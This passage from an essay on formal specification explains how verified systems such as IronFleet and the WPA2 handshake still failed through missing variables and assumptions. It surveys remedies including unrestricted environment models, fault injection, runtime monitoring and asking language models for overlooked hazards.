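The researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs during a study of more than eight months and found none. They note that unverified systems of the same kind have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked well for what they covered. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer. However, three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere.

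Some of these bugs came from false assumptions and others from missing variables. Chapar's algorithm assumed a network that never loses or repeats messages, but its servers used one that can do both. A model that included the network could represent this fault. The crash after 500,000 missed requests came from a missing variable. Code generated from the verified part of Verdi ran out of stack memory, and the proof didn't cover how much memory the code used.

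One of the specification bugs closely resembles the lost payment confirmation. A client that gets no answer from IronFleet sends its request again, so the server has to recognise the repeat. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off this check, and the verifier still accepted the code.

IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that an application could remove duplicates itself. On that view, the specification is adequate if W includes only applications that do so. They added a comment to the code so that anyone building on IronFleet could at least see the assumption.

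### A Wi-Fi handshake that researchers had analysed

KRACK, a 2017 attack on the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2, also relies on a lost confirmation. Researchers had published proof sketches for the core of the protocol in 2005 and judged it secure. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains how the attack works despite that result.

A device and a router agree on an encryption key by exchanging four messages. After receiving the third, the device installs the key, sets a counter to 0, and sends the fourth message as confirmation. The counter goes up with every message the device encrypts. It must never repeat a value under the same key, because an attacker could then decrypt some of the traffic.

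The attack works like this:

1. The attacker blocks the device's confirmation.
2. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to 0.
4. The device encrypts new messages with counter values it has already used.

The attacker never learns the password. As with the double payment, the harm comes from repeating an action whose confirmation went missing.

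A model must include the repeated message, the counter, and a rule for what an attacker gains when a value repeats in order to find this attack. A proof that the two sides agree on a secret key can be correct without any of these. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, who discovered the attack, suggested countermeasures, and the standard's publisher adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers showed that new variants of the attack defeated both their suggested countermeasures and the one the publisher adopted.

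Cremers and colleagues then built what they describe as the first model detailed enough to contain the attacks. It includes the handshake, the encryption counters and the mode that lets a device sleep. Sleep mode made some variants of the attacks possible, though it may look irrelevant to security. They used Tamarin, a protocol-analysis tool, to reproduce the attacks and prove that certain later countermeasures stop them within the model.

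The Wi-Fi standard describes the counter, but the standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and an analyst has to decide which parts to include in the model. Adding the right variables made automated analysis very effective, but the attack was already public by then.

Software that AI agents write can fail in the same way, as Dubray's payment code did. Lim similarly argues that Raft code will be only "as solid as the implementors' assumptions", whether a human or a language model writes it. Lim also thinks implementations would have far more bugs without a formal specification to start from.

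### Letting the environment do anything

One reply to the second premise is to assume as little as possible about the network. The author can let it lose, repeat, delay or alter any message at any time, instead of listing the ways it can fail. Tamarin does this by modelling an attacker who controls the whole network. An author who modelled Chapar's network this way would not have had to predict which messages would be lost or repeated.

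This leaves fewer assumptions, but the environment can still vary only within the model's variables. Tamarin also normally assumes perfect cryptography, so an attacker can't decrypt anything without the key. Under that assumption, resetting the counter does no harm, whatever the attacker does with the messages. Cremers and colleagues had to change the assumption for the attack to appear in the model.

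A completely free environment also makes many requirements impossible to meet. If the network may lose every message, no payment ever goes through. In the Warsaw example, if the shock absorbers could give any reading at any time, the same readings could occur on the runway and in the air. The software receives only these readings, so it would have to respond identically in both situations, and the reversers would sometimes open in flight or stay shut on the ground. No logic can satisfy R without an assumption that links the readings to whether the plane is on the ground.

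Sometimes the remedy lies outside the software. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lifts can't identify who pressed a button or who left, so no program could do this without new equipment in the building.

The practical approach is to start with an unrestricted environment and restrict it only when a counterexample could not happen in reality. This produces false alarms that take time to dismiss. But each restriction is an assumption about the environment, and if the author writes each one down with its reason, the team has a list of what the design relies on. An agent can do most of this work, provided that somebody who knows the domain reviews the list, because the agent may otherwise rule out a fault that can actually occur.

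### Bringing in evidence from outside

The third premise concerns only what can be computed from the model, so another reply is to add information from elsewhere. Recorded runs from production are an obvious source, but they contain only events that have happened and that somebody chose to log. The second charge on a customer's card would appear on the payment company's statement but not in a log of claims and finishes.

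Injecting faults produces events that haven't happened yet. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that runs the real code while repeating and reordering messages, interrupting disk writes, and returning errors from the operating system. It also tests the specification and the verification tools. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including 10 of the 11 in the shim layer. The researchers designed it around those bugs, so these figures don't show how well it would find new ones.

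Because such tests run the real code, they can expose faults that depend on variables nobody modelled, but somebody still has to choose which faults to inject. The toolkit missed the crash caused by exhausted stack memory, which occurs only when a server has fallen very far behind.

Reports of past failures help with that choice. Fonseca and colleagues collected bugs from other distributed systems and looked for the same ones in the verified systems. They also tested whether each bug they found in one verified system occurred in the other two. An agent could do something similar for a new specification by taking every published incident in a comparable system and trying to write the sequence of events in the model's variables. If it can't, as with the lost confirmation in the job queue, the model lacks something that was part of a real incident.

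This seems to be one of the more promising uses of agents here, because it replaces an open question about what is missing with a narrow question about each incident. But it depends on failures that people have already investigated and published, and a new kind of system will have few of those.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A team can also test its assumptions once the software is in use. For an assumption such as "the payment company answers within 30 seconds", the team can write a small program that raises an alarm when an answer takes longer. Such checks can catch assumptions that were wrong from the start or became false later, but they can't directly catch an assumption that nobody wrote down.

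Monitoring the requirement itself avoids part of that problem. In Jackson's warehouse, somebody can count the items on the shelves and compare the total with the expected stock. The count reveals a difference whether it comes from theft, damage, a recording error or something nobody has considered. For the job queue, the team could compare the payment company's daily statement with the list of finished jobs. Two charges for one job would stand out even if nobody had thought about lost confirmations.

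The comparison has to use an independent source. If both numbers came from the queue's own records, they could match even when the customer's statement showed two payments. Similarly, a monitor at Three Mile Island that measured the current to the electromagnet would have matched the faulty indicator.

Independent measurements may also be too imprecise or arrive too late. In Warsaw, the flight recorder registered a radio altitude of about zero from the moment the right leg touched down, while the braking logic still did not count the aircraft as landed. But the reading varied between −2 and 2 feet during the landing, so it could not reliably distinguish rolling on the runway from flying just above it. Even a perfect alarm would have done little to help the crew use the spoilers and reversers, because they could not override the lock on them. Late detection is more useful when the error can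 be undone, as when a shop discovers a double charge the next morning and refunds it.

### Asking a language model what is missing

An engineer can also ask a language model for events, hazards or assumptions that the specification lacks. This is reasonable because the missing knowledge comes from outside the model being checked, and language models are trained on accounts of many failures. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, reports that checking requirements for completeness depends heavily on a thorough understanding of the domain's constraints, limitations and risks. A small team may not have an expert with that understanding.

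The audit of Dubray's payment code shows that agents can do useful work of this kind, but it started from working code and a known business, and nobody knows how many gaps it missed. Agents are also likely to miss the unwritten business facts that cause trouble for Kiro.

Language models answer open questions such as "What have we forgotten?" poorly. It should help to take the written assumptions one at a time and ask the language model what could make each one false. Given "both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the ground", it might well suggest a banked landing, a fast landing in which the wings still carry some of the weight, or a faulty switch. This works only for assumptions that somebody has written down, which is another reason to record them.

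The natural measure of such lists is recall against a list written by experts, but that list may be incomplete too. Suppose experts list 20 hazards for a system and a language model lists 21 valid ones, 14 of which are also on the experts' list. The model's recall is 14/20, or 0.7, and the experts' recall against the model's list is 14/21, or about 0.67. Together the two lists contain 27 different hazards.

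The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither list. The model found 70% of the experts' 20 hazards. If the two lists were independent, it would also have found 70% of all hazards, so its 21 hazards would imply a total of 30. The two lists together contain 27, which would leave three on neither list. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

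The estimate is probably too low, because the lists are not independent. The experts and the language model learned from many of the same textbooks and accident reports, so they tend to find the same hazards and overlook the same ones. Lists from two language models would probably overlap even more. To find gaps in the first list, a team should therefore get the second from people with different experience, such as the staff who handle customers' payment complaints.

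Even a good suggestion needs checking. If a language model suggests that the payment company may delete identifiers after a day, somebody has to ask the company or test its service.
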